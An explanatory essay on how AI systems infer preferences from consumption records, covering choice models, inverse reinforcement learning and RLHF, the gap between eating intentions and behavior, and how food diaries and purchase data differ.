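# Inferring what people want from what they consume when behavior and intentions diverge

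## How systems read consumption as preference

Many AI systems estimate what a person wants from records of what that person bought, ate, clicked or watched. A supermarket app uses receipts, a video service uses viewing time, and a personal assistant uses past orders. Any system that estimates wants from data about a person is a preference learner. Food is a good test of these estimates because people often don't eat the way they intend to, and researchers have measured the difference with surveys, diaries, purchase records and experiments.

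Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the difficulty with a bowl of potato chips. A party guest finishes nearly all the chips, and the host has to decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love chips and want more, or may have eaten without thinking and hope the host will move the bowl. The host can't tell which from the bowl alone. A host who takes the eating as proof of wanting will, in the second case, make things worse while meaning well. The answer may also depend on the food, since the same guest might be glad of more salad.

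The host who refills the bowl is relying on revealed preference, the preference an observer attributes to a person by assuming that the person chose what they wanted. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938. In its simplest form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, someone who takes X when Y was also available counts as finding X at least as good as Y. Enough consistent choices of this kind yield a ranking, but even a person with ordinary tastes can choose inconsistently. In the encyclopedia's example, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket out of politeness, but takes an apple when there is also an orange. Adding the orange reverses the guest's choice between an apple and nothing.

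The alternative is to ask people what they want. These stated preferences have obvious appeal, but behavior has three practical advantages over them. Behavioral data is plentiful, and Kleinberg and colleagues expect survey measures always to be far rarer and more expensive. Behavior is also harder to fake, since anyone who wants to look like a salad eater in a shop's records has to buy salad. Finally, it can be recorded without a questionnaire, so people don't have to put their tastes into words. Inferring preferences from behavior is also often sound. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) argues that when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, the child reveals a legitimate preference that the ice cream parlor should cater to. Much everyday food choice is probably like this.

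### From choice shares to utilities

People do not pick the same snack every time, so a preference learner needs a rule that connects wants to frequencies. The standard rule gives each option *i* a utility *u*, a number for how much the person values it, and makes the probability of choosing an option rise with the exponential of its utility:

P(i) = exp(u_i / σ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / σ)

The sum in the denominator runs over everything on offer. The noise scale σ sets how erratic the choices are. When σ is near zero, the person almost always takes the best option, and when it is very large, they choose nearly at random. Economists call this the multinomial logit model, and computer scientists call it a softmax or Boltzmann rule.

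The rule can be inverted, so an observer can calculate differences in utility from choice shares. Suppose that on 100 evenings a person has both chips and carrots within reach, and takes chips 80 times and carrots 20 times. Dividing the probability of chips by that of carrots cancels the shared denominator and leaves exp((u_chips − u_carrots)/σ) = 80/20 = 4. With σ set to 1 by convention, the utility difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. An even split would give a difference of zero, and a 99-to-1 split would give about 4.6. Larger differences push the probabilities toward 0 or 1, as *ResponseRank* (2025) points out, so the shares indicate the strength of a preference as well as its direction. They don't determine the utilities themselves, because adding ten to both would leave the choice probabilities unchanged.

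The estimate also yields predictions. If a third snack is added that the person values exactly as much as carrots, the three options have weights of 4, 1 and 1, and the chips' share should fall from 80% to about 67%. With a hundred evenings of data, the 95% range for the difference runs from roughly 0.9 to 1.9 if the choices are independent. A thousand evenings with the same split would narrow it to between 1.2 and 1.5. More data reduces this statistical uncertainty but doesn't resolve the host's doubt about whether eating the chips meant wanting them.

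The exponential form has two main justifications, which explain the twenty carrot evenings differently. In the economists' version, each option has some extra utility on each occasion, due to a passing mood for example, that the person knows about and the observer does not. If these extras follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the exponential formula. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) shows how an analyst can then recover the utilities by logistic regression. On this account the person never makes a mistake, so carrots were the better snack on those twenty evenings.

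Machine learning researchers more often assume that the person tries to choose the best option and sometimes fails. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) replace 1/σ with a coefficient for how rational the person is, and derive the rule for someone who settles for options that are, on average, close enough to the best. Under this assumption, the carrot evenings could be mistakes.

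Systems that read consumption as preference assign higher utility to the food a person chooses more often. This rule allows for occasional mistakes, but not for someone who regularly eats what they would rather not. A learner that relies on it will therefore mistake a steady tendency to eat whatever is at hand for a preference.

The denominator also assumes that both snacks were available every evening. Jeon and colleagues stress that the learner needs the person's actual options and may get them wrong when it has to infer them. Suppose there were no carrots in the house on 60 of the 100 evenings, and the person took each snack 20 times on the other 40. The totals are still 80 and 20, but the utility difference is now zero because the person chose the two snacks equally often when both were available.

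### Recommenders, robots and language models

Systems that learn from people use versions of this rule. Recommenders, which pick items that a user is likely to want, infer preferences mainly from behavior and from ratings of items already experienced. According to *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), they ask users directly mainly at the start, when a new member rates a few chosen items. One common training method, Bayesian personalized ranking, takes pairs of items, one that the user interacted with and one that the user did not, and adjusts their scores until the first usually scores higher. It converts the difference in scores into a probability using the formula from the two-snack example.

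Food recommenders use different evidence depending on the product. *Food Recommender Systems* (Trattner and Elsweiler, 2017) tabulates 25 works in the field. Most of the recipe recommenders learned from ratings, while all three grocery recommenders learned from purchases. A more recent system, described in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026), learns from wine purchases. It groups wines into categories by region, grape and price tier, and predicts which unfamiliar category a customer will buy next.

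Developers commonly test recommenders against behavior too. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) observes that the usual accuracy measures, such as click-through rates, treat what users do as the ground truth for how satisfied they are. A recommender therefore gets full credit for correctly predicting clicks that users regret.

Inverse reinforcement learning extends the rule from single choices to sequences. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and searches for the behavior that earns the most over time. The inverse problem starts with the behavior and searches for the reward function that would explain it. For a grocery shopper, the situation might be the contents of the kitchen. Buying bread today changes what is there tomorrow, so the learner has to value an action by its immediate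 reward plus the discounted value of where it leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here *s* is the present situation, *a* the action, *s′* the next situation, V(s′) the value of being in it, and γ a discount factor below 1. The learner proposes a reward function, calculates the Q-values, substitutes them for the utilities in the exponential rule, and compares the predicted actions with the real ones. It then adjusts the reward function and repeats until the fit is good. Keeping track of the situation can help distinguish a shopper who walks past the bread because they dislike it from one who already has a loaf at home.

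Econometricians had developed nearly the same method as inverse reinforcement learning, called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two approaches produce the same choice probabilities. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Routes are an easy case, since presumably few drivers wish they had different preferences about them.

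Systems can also infer preferences from purchase histories. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the example of a marketing analyst who uses coupon redemptions and past purchases to predict how customers will respond to a new offer. Whether the customers approve of their own purchases hardly matters for that prediction, but it is very important for an assistant meant to shop on their behalf.

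Developers of language models use the two-option version of the rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model then learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers the first. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that this model, called Bradley-Terry, is a binary logit. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 80 times in 100, the scores should end up about 1.39 apart, the same gap as between the chips and the carrots. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version.

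This method applies the same arithmetic to a different kind of evidence. Rawat distinguishes it from inverse reinforcement learning because the method is not meant to explain what people did. A rater who compares two answers is giving an opinion on request, which is closer to stating a preference than to revealing one through consumption.

### A 2021 method that learned from food logs

An older food system inferred what people wanted directly from what they ate. In *Learning Personal Food Preferences via Food Logs Embedding*, Metwally, Leong and colleagues (2021) wanted to recommend meals that suited both the nutritional goals and the tastes of people with conditions such as diabetes. Ratings seemed a poor guide to taste, because people do not rate everything they eat and probably review only the foods they feel strongly about. The researchers instead used food logs from diet-tracking apps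 and treated the foods that appeared most often in a person's log as that person's preferences.

To count the foods a person ate most often, the program had to match each log entry, such as "Trader Joe's, Chicken Sausage, Sweet Italian Style", to one of 155 food categories in a US Department of Agriculture database. It turned each food name into an embedding, a list of 300 numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways. It then found the database food with the closest embedding, copied that food's category, and tallied the categories to find the ten most frequent. Early versions matched fresh blueberries to "Fresh corn custard, Puerto Rican style" because both names contain "fresh", so the researchers removed generic words. On 34 logs, the best version labeled about half of the entries correctly and recovered 82% of a person's ten most frequently eaten foods, counting overlapping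 categories as matches.

That 82% measures how well the program recovered what people had eaten. Nobody asked the 34 people whether they liked those foods or wanted to keep eating them. The embedding technique is now dated, and a current language model would presumably label the entries far better, but better labels would only make the tally more exact. The tally is still useful, because people follow dietary advice more successfully when they know the food and how to prepare it, and frequency is a sensible measure of familiarity. Frequency is a riskier measure of preference when users are trying to change their diet, as the intended users of this system may well be.

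### What a person did, intended and would endorse

Some economists would deny that the host can misread the guest at all. On the behaviorist view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with a "mentalist" one, preferences are just patterns of choice. The guest chose the chips, so the guest preferred them. This view is coherent, and it may be all that anyone needs for prediction. But if "preferred" means only "chose", the host needs a further reason to think that refilling the bowl does the guest any good.

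What a person does, what they intend to do, and what would be good by their own standards can all differ. Suppose a guest decides on the way to a party not to eat any chips, then eats the whole bowl. Thinking it over the next morning, the guest might conclude that a ban on party snacks is joyless and that a handful among friends is worth having. Actions can be careless, but intentions can also be too strict or rest on bad information.

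Consumption records are direct evidence for only the first question. Researchers can investigate the second by asking people beforehand. The third is the hardest. Philosophers sometimes describe the answer as what a person would prefer after full deliberation, with all the relevant information and "in a calm mood", but according to the encyclopedia there is no easy way to work out what that would be. Researchers often settle for an ideal preference, which is what a person says they would like to choose as opposed to what they usually choose. This is a useful substitute, although it still relies on what people report in surveys.

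Writers on AI alignment make similar distinctions. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes an agent that follows its user's instructions or expressed intentions from one that serves the user's preferences, interests or values. (An expressed intention here is about what the agent should do, so someone who tells an assistant to order "the usual" has expressed one even if they intend to eat differently.) *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that developers rely heavily on preferences in practice, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want, although a consensus is emerging that revealed preferences are not enough.

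Beshears and colleagues use "normative preferences" to mean preferences that represent a person's actual interests. They list five circumstances in which choices are likely to be a poor guide to these preferences: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. At least two of these apply to the party, since the guest did not ask for the bowl to be there and the pleasure comes before any cost.

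Their evidence on passive choice, from retirement savings, shows how far behavior can move without any obvious change in what people want. At four companies, between 25% and 43% of employees had joined the savings plan six months after being hired when they had to sign up. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. The only change was which employees had to fill in a form, but even with the two closest figures, 43% and 86%, the exponential rule would put the change in utility at about 2.1 units, 1.5 times the gap between the chips and the carrots.

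## The gap between intending to eat well and doing so

The guest who decided not to eat any chips and then ate the whole bowl acted against an intention, which is a decision to act in a certain way or an instruction people give themselves. In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) distinguish how much a person means to do, such as eating vegetables five nights a week, from how committed they are to doing it.

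Wishes, goals, attitudes and forecasts are easy to confuse with intentions. Someone can wish they ate like a friend who loves salad without planning to change anything. A goal is an outcome, such as lower blood pressure, and a person can have one before deciding how to reach it. An attitude is an evaluation, such as thinking that oily fish is healthy or that it tastes unpleasant. A forecast is what someone expects to do, and it can contradict an intention. A party guest may intend to skip the chips but expect, from experience, to eat them. When an app asks "How often will you cook this week?", one user may answer with an intention and another with a forecast.

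The intention-behavior gap is the difference between what a person intends to do and what they then do. Measuring it requires an intention specific enough to compare with behavior. An intention to buy vegetables this week can be checked against a receipt, but an intention to "eat better" is too vague. Sheeran and Webb report that most of the gap comes from people who fail to do what they intended, called "inclined abstainers", rather than from people who do what they never intended.

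### How well intentions predict eating

Much of the research on this gap uses the theory of planned behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. According to the theory, a person's intention to eat vegetables with dinner depends on their attitude toward doing so, on whether they think other people would approve (the subjective norm), and on how easy they expect it to be (perceived behavioral control). The intention then leads to the behavior, and perceived control also helps predict whether the person follows through.

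The theory of planned behavior predicts intentions better than it predicts behavior. *From intention–behavior gap to dietary affordances* (McIntosh, Griffiths and colleagues, 2026) summarizes meta-analyses in which the theory's variables explain around 40% of the variance in intentions but only 20 to 30% of the variance in behavior, leaving at least 70% of the differences in what people do unexplained. The gap can be wider in single studies. *Expanding the theory of planned behavior to predict fruits and vegetables consumption* reports 75% for intentions and 31% for behavior among women in Saudi Arabia. Part of the gap is unsurprising because attitudes and intentions are both answers to a questionnaire, while behavior also depends on what happens in the kitchen and the shop.

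Intentions correlate moderately with behavior. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, combine six meta-analyses of studies that measured intentions first and behavior later, and get an average correlation of 0.42. *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices* reports a correlation of 0.45 for food choices. If intentions and behavior both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.45 means that someone with a stronger intention than most people has about a 65% chance of also doing the behavior more than most. A preference learner needs to infer intentions from behavior, and the same probability applies in that direction. Someone who eats more vegetables than most people has about a 65% chance of having a stronger intention than most to eat them, compared with 50% if intentions and behavior were unrelated.

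### What happens when experimenters change intentions

A correlation can't establish that intentions cause behavior, since people may intend to go on doing what they already do. When researchers control for past behavior, Conner and Norman's average falls from 0.42 to 0.22. A better test is to strengthen the intentions of one randomly chosen group and see whether its behavior changes too. Webb and Sheeran (2006) combined 47 such experiments, covering many behaviors besides eating, in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* They measured effects as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread among individuals).

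The average effect was d = 0.66 on intentions and d = 0.36 on behavior. The average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of people in the comparison groups, but scored higher on behavior than only about 64% of them. These percentages compare groups, so they don't measure the share of intentions that people carried out.

Intentions probably affect behavior, but other things also changed in these experiments. Conner and Norman note that Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 studies in which the treatment barely changed intentions (d = 0.07), and behavior still changed by d = 0.20. Some treatments may have worked by making people more confident, for example.

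The results for healthy eating look somewhat more encouraging than those for physical activity. In *Effective techniques for changing physical activity and healthy eating intentions and behaviour*, McDermott, Oliver and colleagues (2016) found effects of 0.79 on intentions to eat healthily and 0.59 on healthy eating, compared with 0.57 and 0.29 for physical activity. The estimates for eating are imprecise, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 1.12 for intentions and 0.35 to 0.83 for behavior. For both eating and physical activity, telling people about the consequences of their behavior was associated with stronger intentions, but no technique had a significant positive effect on behavior.

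Both meta-analyses probably exaggerate the drop from intention to behavior. They included only experiments that produced a significant change in intentions, which favors studies where chance inflated that change. They did not select studies by their behavior results. Conner and Norman cite a separate review of 70 interventions that aimed to change intentions, in which the average effect on intentions was only 0.34. Some of the fall from 0.66 to 0.36 may therefore come from how the reviewers chose studies for the two meta-analyses.

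### High correlations and large gaps

A correlation between intentions and behavior can be high even when everyone does less than they intended, because it measures only whether people with stronger intentions tend to do more. If five people intend to cook three, four, five, six and seven dinners this week, and each cooks two fewer than planned, the correlation is a perfect 1.

In *Healthy and Sustainable Food Shopping*, Blanke, Billieux and Vögele (2022) surveyed staff at an Irish college about how they intended to shop for groceries and how they actually shopped, scoring the answers on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. Intentions to shop healthily averaged 1.38, about one point above the average of 0.40 for healthy shopping, though the two had a correlation of 0.64. For sustainable shopping, intentions averaged 0.77 and behavior −0.37, with a correlation of 0.57.

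Blanke and colleagues report these gaps as d = 0.97 for health and d = 1.78 for sustainability, and conclude that people find it harder to act on sustainable intentions than on healthy ones. But those values don't follow from their published averages and standard deviations. The usual calculation gives about 1.26 for health and 1.16 for sustainability, which reverses the order, although the sustainability gap is still slightly larger in raw points (1.14 against 0.98). Both gaps are large, but the survey is weak evidence that one is larger than the other. It is also limited as evidence about shoppers in general, because only 144 people took part, about 10% of those invited, and most had a university degree.

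The survey also relied on people to report both their intentions and their behavior. Someone who sees themselves as a healthy eater may rate both highly, which would raise the correlation. An Italian study, *Predicting the Adoption of a Sustainable Diet in Adults*, suggests that this effect can be large. The theory of planned behavior explained 54% of the variance in how sustainably people thought they ate, but only 13% of the variance in a score for how closely they followed a Mediterranean diet. A Mediterranean diet is not quite the same as a sustainable one, so self-perception may account for only part of the difference. Diaries and purchase records also have errors, but they don't depend on people rating their own diets.

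For snacks, intentions and behavior can be almost uncorrelated. *The Role of Psychological Factors in Young Adult Snacking* (Green, Mullan and Dorina, 2025) surveyed 323 Australians aged 18 to 30. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "Over the next week, I will try to avoid eating unhealthy snacks" and reported how often they usually ate three kinds of snack. The correlations with this intention were −0.07 for sweet snacks, −0.08 for savory snacks and 0.02 for sugary drinks. It would have been nearly impossible to tell which participants meant to cut down from how often they snacked.

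The study does not establish that the intentions failed, because it compared plans for the coming week with usual habits and did not measure what people ate that week. Heavy snackers may also have the most reason to decide to stop, which would hide any progress that people with strong intentions had already made. The sample was 94% women, and Green and colleagues collected the data in 2021, when more than a third of participants were living under COVID-19 restrictions.

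Green and colleagues also suggest that intentions to avoid something predict behavior less well than intentions to do something. In line with this, Conner and Norman report that, in experiments on attitudes, interventions had larger effects when they encouraged a behavior than when they discouraged one. If Green and colleagues are right, a shopping record is a poorer guide to what people are trying to give up than to what they are trying to eat more of.

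### Why people eat otherwise than they intend

Suppose a shopper tells an app that they intend to cook vegetables four nights this week, but then buys mostly frozen pizza. The app's best response depends on why they bought the pizza.

The intention may have been weak, or the shopper may have changed their mind. Conner and Norman cite a study in which intentions correlated with behavior at 0.60 among people whose intentions were more stable over time, and at 0.27 among people whose intentions were less stable. If the shopper decided on Monday that four nights was too many, the pizza may be better evidence of what they now want than Sunday's answer. Forgetting is different, because the intention hasn't changed. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8% of healthy young participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when their attention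 was divided. A reminder would help a shopper who forgot, but it would only annoy one who had changed their mind.

Habit is another possible explanation. A habit is behavior that familiar surroundings trigger with little deliberation, such as reaching for the same box in the same aisle. *Effects of Habit and Intention on Behavior* (Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 267 studies, found that habit and intention each helped predict behavior independently of the other. According to Sheeran and Webb, experience with a behavior at first makes intentions better predictors of it, because the intentions become more stable. With further repetition, the behavior becomes automatic and intentions predict it less well. When a shopper keeps buying the same thing, later purchases may therefore reveal less about what they want than earlier ones, although a preference learner usually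 treats a long run of identical purchases as its strongest evidence.

A shopper may buy pizza without any lapse, because vegetables cost too much that week or the shop had run out of them. A learner that sees only the purchases will then underestimate how much the shopper wants vegetables. Conner and Norman report that intentions predict health behavior less well among people in more deprived circumstances, perhaps because the same plan takes more of their spare money, time and effort. Price and availability can therefore make purchases a misleading guide to what people with the fewest options want.

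A receipt records what a whole household bought, so a learner that assigns it all to the account holder may be describing the wrong person's tastes. The pizza may be for a teenager, while the shopper eats something else. Or the shopper may have bought vegetables before and thrown them away because nobody else would eat them.

Temptation differs from all of these because the shopper did want the pizza. Sheeran and Webb note that many intentions involve a conflict between what people think they should do and what they would enjoy. People may also form intentions when they are calm and full, and then underestimate how hunger will affect them. Economists attribute some reversals of intention to present bias, the extra weight people give to the present. The purchase is good evidence that the shopper wanted pizza at that moment, but not that they would want the app to suggest it again next week.

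Finally, the shopper may never have intended to cook vegetables and said otherwise only to make a good impression. *Innovative and ecological*, an article on research methods, warns that people may overstate their environmentally friendly behavior to meet social expectations. They could overstate their intentions for the same reason. In that case, there is no intention-behavior gap, and the receipts already showed what the shopper intended. An app that adjusted its estimate toward the stated intention would recommend vegetables to someone who had never planned to eat them.

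### How much surroundings explain

McIntosh and colleagues argue that researchers have attributed too much of the gap to weak motivation or poor self-control. In their account of sustainable eating, people choose from the options that their money, time, skills and surroundings make realistic. They call these options "dietary affordances". For a parent with irregular working hours and little money, a ready meal is a reliable way to feed the family. A plant-based meal cooked from scratch might take too long, spoil before anyone cooks it, or go uneaten.

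The paper turns this idea into a formula that resembles the exponential rule for choices. Each option gets a weight,

weight = H · exp(γ(V + P))

and the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of all the available options. V is how well the option is expected to serve what the person cares about. P is how reliably they can carry it out, given prices, stock, preparation time and whether the household will accept it. H is the strength of the habit, and γ sets how consistently the person picks the option with the highest score.

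Suppose a parent's value V is one point higher for lentil stew than for a ready meal, but the ready meal is one point higher on reliability, so the two options have equal scores. If habit gives the ready meal four times the weight of the stew, the parent will choose it 80% of the time. A learner that used the ordinary exponential rule with a noise scale of 1 would get the order backwards, concluding that the parent values the ready meal 1.39 points more than the stew.

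McIntosh and colleagues present the formula as a proposal, with hypotheses for others to test but no new data. One hypothesis is that intentions should predict behavior best where prices are stable and shops reliably stock the food. The Irish grocery survey gives the account some indirect support, since 87.5% of respondents scored low on perceived control over sustainable shopping, compared with 56.3% for healthy shopping. But perceived control is only a person's opinion of their circumstances. The formula also counts habit as part of what makes an option likely, so evidence that people buy ready meals out of habit would fit it without showing that their present surroundings cause them to do so.

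### Biscuits for the children and a diet out of reach

A parent who never eats biscuits might buy two packets a week for the children. The parent intended to buy them and did, so there is no intention-behavior gap. A preference learner could still wrongly infer that the parent likes biscuits if it mistook who eats them. If the parent had instead intended to give the children fruit, and bought biscuits after they refused it, there would be a gap. That gap would concern what the parent feeds the children and would reveal nothing about the parent's own diet.

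Someone who would like to eat fresh fish twice a week, but knows before shopping that they can't afford it, has a wish and perhaps a goal, but hardly an intention, since they aren't planning to buy any. By the definition used here, there is no gap. McIntosh and colleagues define the gap more broadly, as a discrepancy between the goals or intentions that people endorse and what they do, so by their definition this person may well have one. If the same person sets out to buy fish, finds that the price has gone up and comes home with beans, there is a gap by either definition. The definition used here covers only the difference between plan and action, whatever the cause, so this gap shouldn't be treated as a failure of willpower. In both cases the receipts contain no fish, and a learner that inferred indifference from them would have no reason to mention cheaper frozen fish.

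## What food diaries and purchase records each show

Suppose a household buys four biscuits a day, and the person who does the shopping keeps a food diary that lists only one. Both numbers describe behavior, since a food diary is a person's own record of what they ate. They could differ because the children ate the other three biscuits, or because the shopper forgot to write some down. An app that labeled the difference an intention-behavior gap would be using the diary as if it showed how the shopper meant to eat. To find such a gap, the app would also need data on how many biscuits the shopper had planned to eat, which usually takes a survey.

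### How the records work

People fill in a food diary as they eat, while in a 24-hour recall they list the previous day's food from memory. The UK's national surveys use an online recall program called Intake24, which takes people through the day more than once and shows photographs to help them estimate portions. Diaries and recalls record what one person eats, including restaurant meals, but they depend on that person's memory and honesty.

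Purchase records avoid both problems. A supermarket loyalty card logs each product with its price, quantity and time of purchase, often for years, and the shopper only has to scan the card. *Shopping Data for Population Health Surveillance* (Suhag, Burgess and Skatova, 2025) lists these advantages but cautions that the cards record purchasing rather than consumption. The cards also miss whatever the household buys elsewhere. Some market-research companies partly fill this gap by paying or persuading households to scan everything they bring home from any shop.

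Checking a dietary recall against another questionnaire is a weak test because both may share the same biases, as *Intake Biomarkers for Nutrition and Health* points out. Doubly labeled water provides a check that doesn't rely on what people report. A participant drinks water enriched with two harmless isotopes, deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) and oxygen-18. Deuterium leaves the body only in water, such as urine and sweat. Oxygen-18 also leaves in exhaled carbon dioxide, so it disappears faster. Researchers measure both rates from urine samples and use the difference to calculate how much carbon dioxide the body produced, and from that how much energy the person used. Someone whose weight is steady eats about as much energy as they use, so the result indicates how much they ate, though not which foods.

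The National Diet and Nutrition Survey used this method to check the recalls of 279 people in the UK between 2019 and 2022. On average, people reported eating about 30% less energy than they used. The shortfall was 17% for children aged 4 to 10 and 36% for people aged 16 to 49. An earlier version of the survey, which used paper diaries, found an overall shortfall of 29%.

Some of the energy may be missing because people ate less while keeping a record. Timing also matters, since only 39% of participants completed their recalls while researchers were measuring their energy use, and 30% never reported a Saturday or Sunday, when people tend to eat more. But other studies also find under-reporting. *Validity of Dietary Assessment Methods* (Burrows, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 59 studies of adults that used doubly labeled water, and most found significant under-reporting.

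A 2025 analysis of British and American surveys originally put the level of misreporting above 50%, but *Author Correction* (Bajunaid, Niu and colleagues, 2025) lowered it to 27.4% to correct a mix-up between kilojoules and megajoules. The analysis compared people's reports with the energy use that an equation predicted for them, so its figure doesn't measure the same thing as the UK survey's 30%.

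### Which foods are missing

Runions, Jaacks and colleagues compared dietary recalls with food purchases to find out which foods people leave out of their recalls. Their report, *A comparison of national dietary surveys* (Food Standards Scotland, January 2026), used recalls from 3,447 people aged 16 and over and about 1,700 children. The purchases came from a panel of 30,000 households across Great Britain that scan the food they bring home. The researchers scaled the recalls up to the whole Scottish population for a year and compared the totals for each type of food.

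Dividing those totals by 365 days and by the 5.35 million people in Scotland aged two and over gives the following amounts, in kilocalories per person per day:

| Food | Recalled | Purchased | Purchased ÷ recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirits | 4 | 37 | 9.0 |
| Cakes and pastries | 43 | 206 | 4.8 |
| Confectionery | 50 | 143 | 2.9 |
| Cheese | 31 | 79 | 2.6 |
| Milk | 61 | 139 | 2.3 |
| Biscuits | 76 | 161 | 2.1 |
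| Wine | 19 | 37 | 2.0 |
| Yogurt | 23 | 26 | 1.1 |
| Soft drinks (not diet) | 28 | 32 | 1.1 |
| Fruit | 59 | 66 | 1.1 |
| Bread | 136 | 148 | 1.1 |

Runions and colleagues give each difference as a percentage of the average of the two sources, which makes the gaps look smaller. Their 72% difference for biscuits means people bought about twice as much as they recalled eating, and the 131% difference for cakes and pastries means they bought nearly five times as much.

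In a comparison of food diaries with purchase records, alcohol, biscuits, confectionery, and cakes and pastries appeared to be among the foods most under-reported in the diaries. Figures for bread, yogurt, fruit and soft drinks were similar in both sources, but the purchase data left out soft drinks bought to consume on the go, which could hide some under-reporting.

The figure for cakes is probably too high. The purchase category includes "morning goods", a trade term that usually covers products such as crumpets, teacakes and rolls, and some of these may count as bread in the recalls. The nutrients also suggest that the two categories cover different foods. Purchases in this category contained 4.8 times as much energy as the recalls, but only 3.3 times as much sugar and more than seven times as much fiber. If people had only left out cakes like the ones they reported, all three ratios should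 be similar. The figure for cheese has a similar problem, because the cheese category in the recalls excludes cheese in mixed dishes.

Food waste explains some of the remaining difference. The report cites an estimate that bakery items make up 23% of food waste, but that isn't the share of bakery items that people throw away. For waste alone to explain the difference for biscuits, households would have to throw out more than half of those they buy, which is hard to believe. The two sources also used different nutrient databases and covered different people. The panel was designed to represent Great Britain rather than Scotland, and the adult recalls date from 2021, when the pandemic was still affecting how people ate.

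### Comparing both records for the same people

The Scottish recalls and purchases came from different people, so they can't show whether someone who buys more biscuits also reports eating more of them. Other studies have collected both kinds of record from each participant.

A Chicago study followed 196 people who did most of their household's food shopping. For 14 days, participants kept receipts for everything the household bought, including restaurant meals. Staff visited their homes to photograph the packaging, and dietitians conducted about three 24-hour recalls with each participant during the same two weeks. The researchers scored both records from 0 to 100 for how well they matched US dietary guidelines. The median scores were almost identical, at 60.9 for purchases and 60.1 for recalls.

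Two records can have similar medians even when many individuals score very differently on each. The concordance correlation, which reaches 1 only if each person gets the same score from both records, was 0.57. It was 0.61 for fiber but 0.10 for total fat, so a household's purchases were a very poor guide to how fatty the shopper's own diet was.

*Are food and beverage purchases reflective of dietary intake?* (Colizzi, Stuber and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger difference between the two scores. The Dutch study compared loyalty-card data for 227 people with their answers to a 40-item diet questionnaire. On a scale from 0 to 130, the average score was 53 for purchases and 87 for reported eating, and the correlation between the two was 0.31. People may have described their diets too favorably, but the scoring could also produce a gap. The Chicago score measured food relative to total calories,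 so it could stay the same if some purchases were missing. The Dutch score gave points for the daily amount of fruit, vegetables and other recommended foods a person bought, so it fell when they bought these foods elsewhere. The card covered one supermarket chain, and 93% of participants had visited another food retailer in the past two weeks. The researchers could adjust for this only roughly.

How much a person eats is especially hard to infer from loyalty card records. *Supermarket Transaction Records In Dietary Evaluation* (STRIDE; Jenneson, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) compared three months of purchases by 686 customers of a UK retailer with a questionnaire about what they ate over the same period. The correlation between the energy a household bought and the energy the participant reported eating was 0.02. For someone eating about 2,000 kilocalories a day, the household's purchases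 could plausibly be from 400 to 10,000 kilocalories a day.

The STRIDE researchers tried to correct for household size by dividing the food according to each member's recommended energy intake. In their example, a 30-year-old woman who lives with a partner of the same age and a three-year-old is assigned 36% of everything. This method also assigns the child a share of any wine. The correction narrowed the range only somewhat, to between 22% and 343% of what participants reported eating. Even for people living alone, purchases ranged from 23% to 393% of reported intake, so other members of the household can't be the main problem. Jenneson and colleagues suggest that some customers bought most of their food elsewhere, while others shopped for friends or relatives or wasted a lot of food.

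The make-up of a diet was easier to estimate from purchases than the total amount eaten. The share of energy from saturated fat in purchases was typically between 0.6 and 1.6 times the reported share. A customer who does half their shopping at another store may still buy a similar mix of foods at both.

In the Finnish LoCard study, how well purchase records matched reported diets depended heavily on the food. Researchers compared the purchases of 11,983 loyalty-card holders with how often they reported eating 18 types of food. They measured agreement with a statistic called gamma. Among pairs of people who fall into different categories on both measures, gamma is the share ranked in the same order by both minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Gamma was as high as 0.75 for margarine, meaning that in about 87% of those pairs, the person who bought more also reported eating it more often.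 For cooked and canned vegetables it was as low as 0.12, or about 56% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. People can easily count how often they spread margarine on bread, but vegetables mixed into stews and sauces are harder to count. Agreement was generally better for people who lived alone than for couples, and for those who did most of their shopping with the card's retailer.

### Where eighty biscuits might go

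An invented household shows how several ordinary causes can add up to a large difference between the records. A 30-year-old woman lives with her partner and their three-year-old. Over four weeks, her loyalty card records 80 biscuits and her food diary lists 24, leaving 56 unaccounted for. Suppose this is what happened to them:

- The family threw away 6 that had gone stale.
- Her partner, the child and some visitors ate 34.
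- She ate 12 that she forgot to write down.
- She ate 4 that she left out because she was embarrassed.

The woman therefore ate 40 biscuits, including the 24 in her diary. Of the 56 missing from the diary, she left out only 4 because of how she wanted to appear. An app with only the totals could not infer this, because 80 biscuits bought and 24 recorded would also fit a household in which nobody else likes biscuits and she hid 50 of them.

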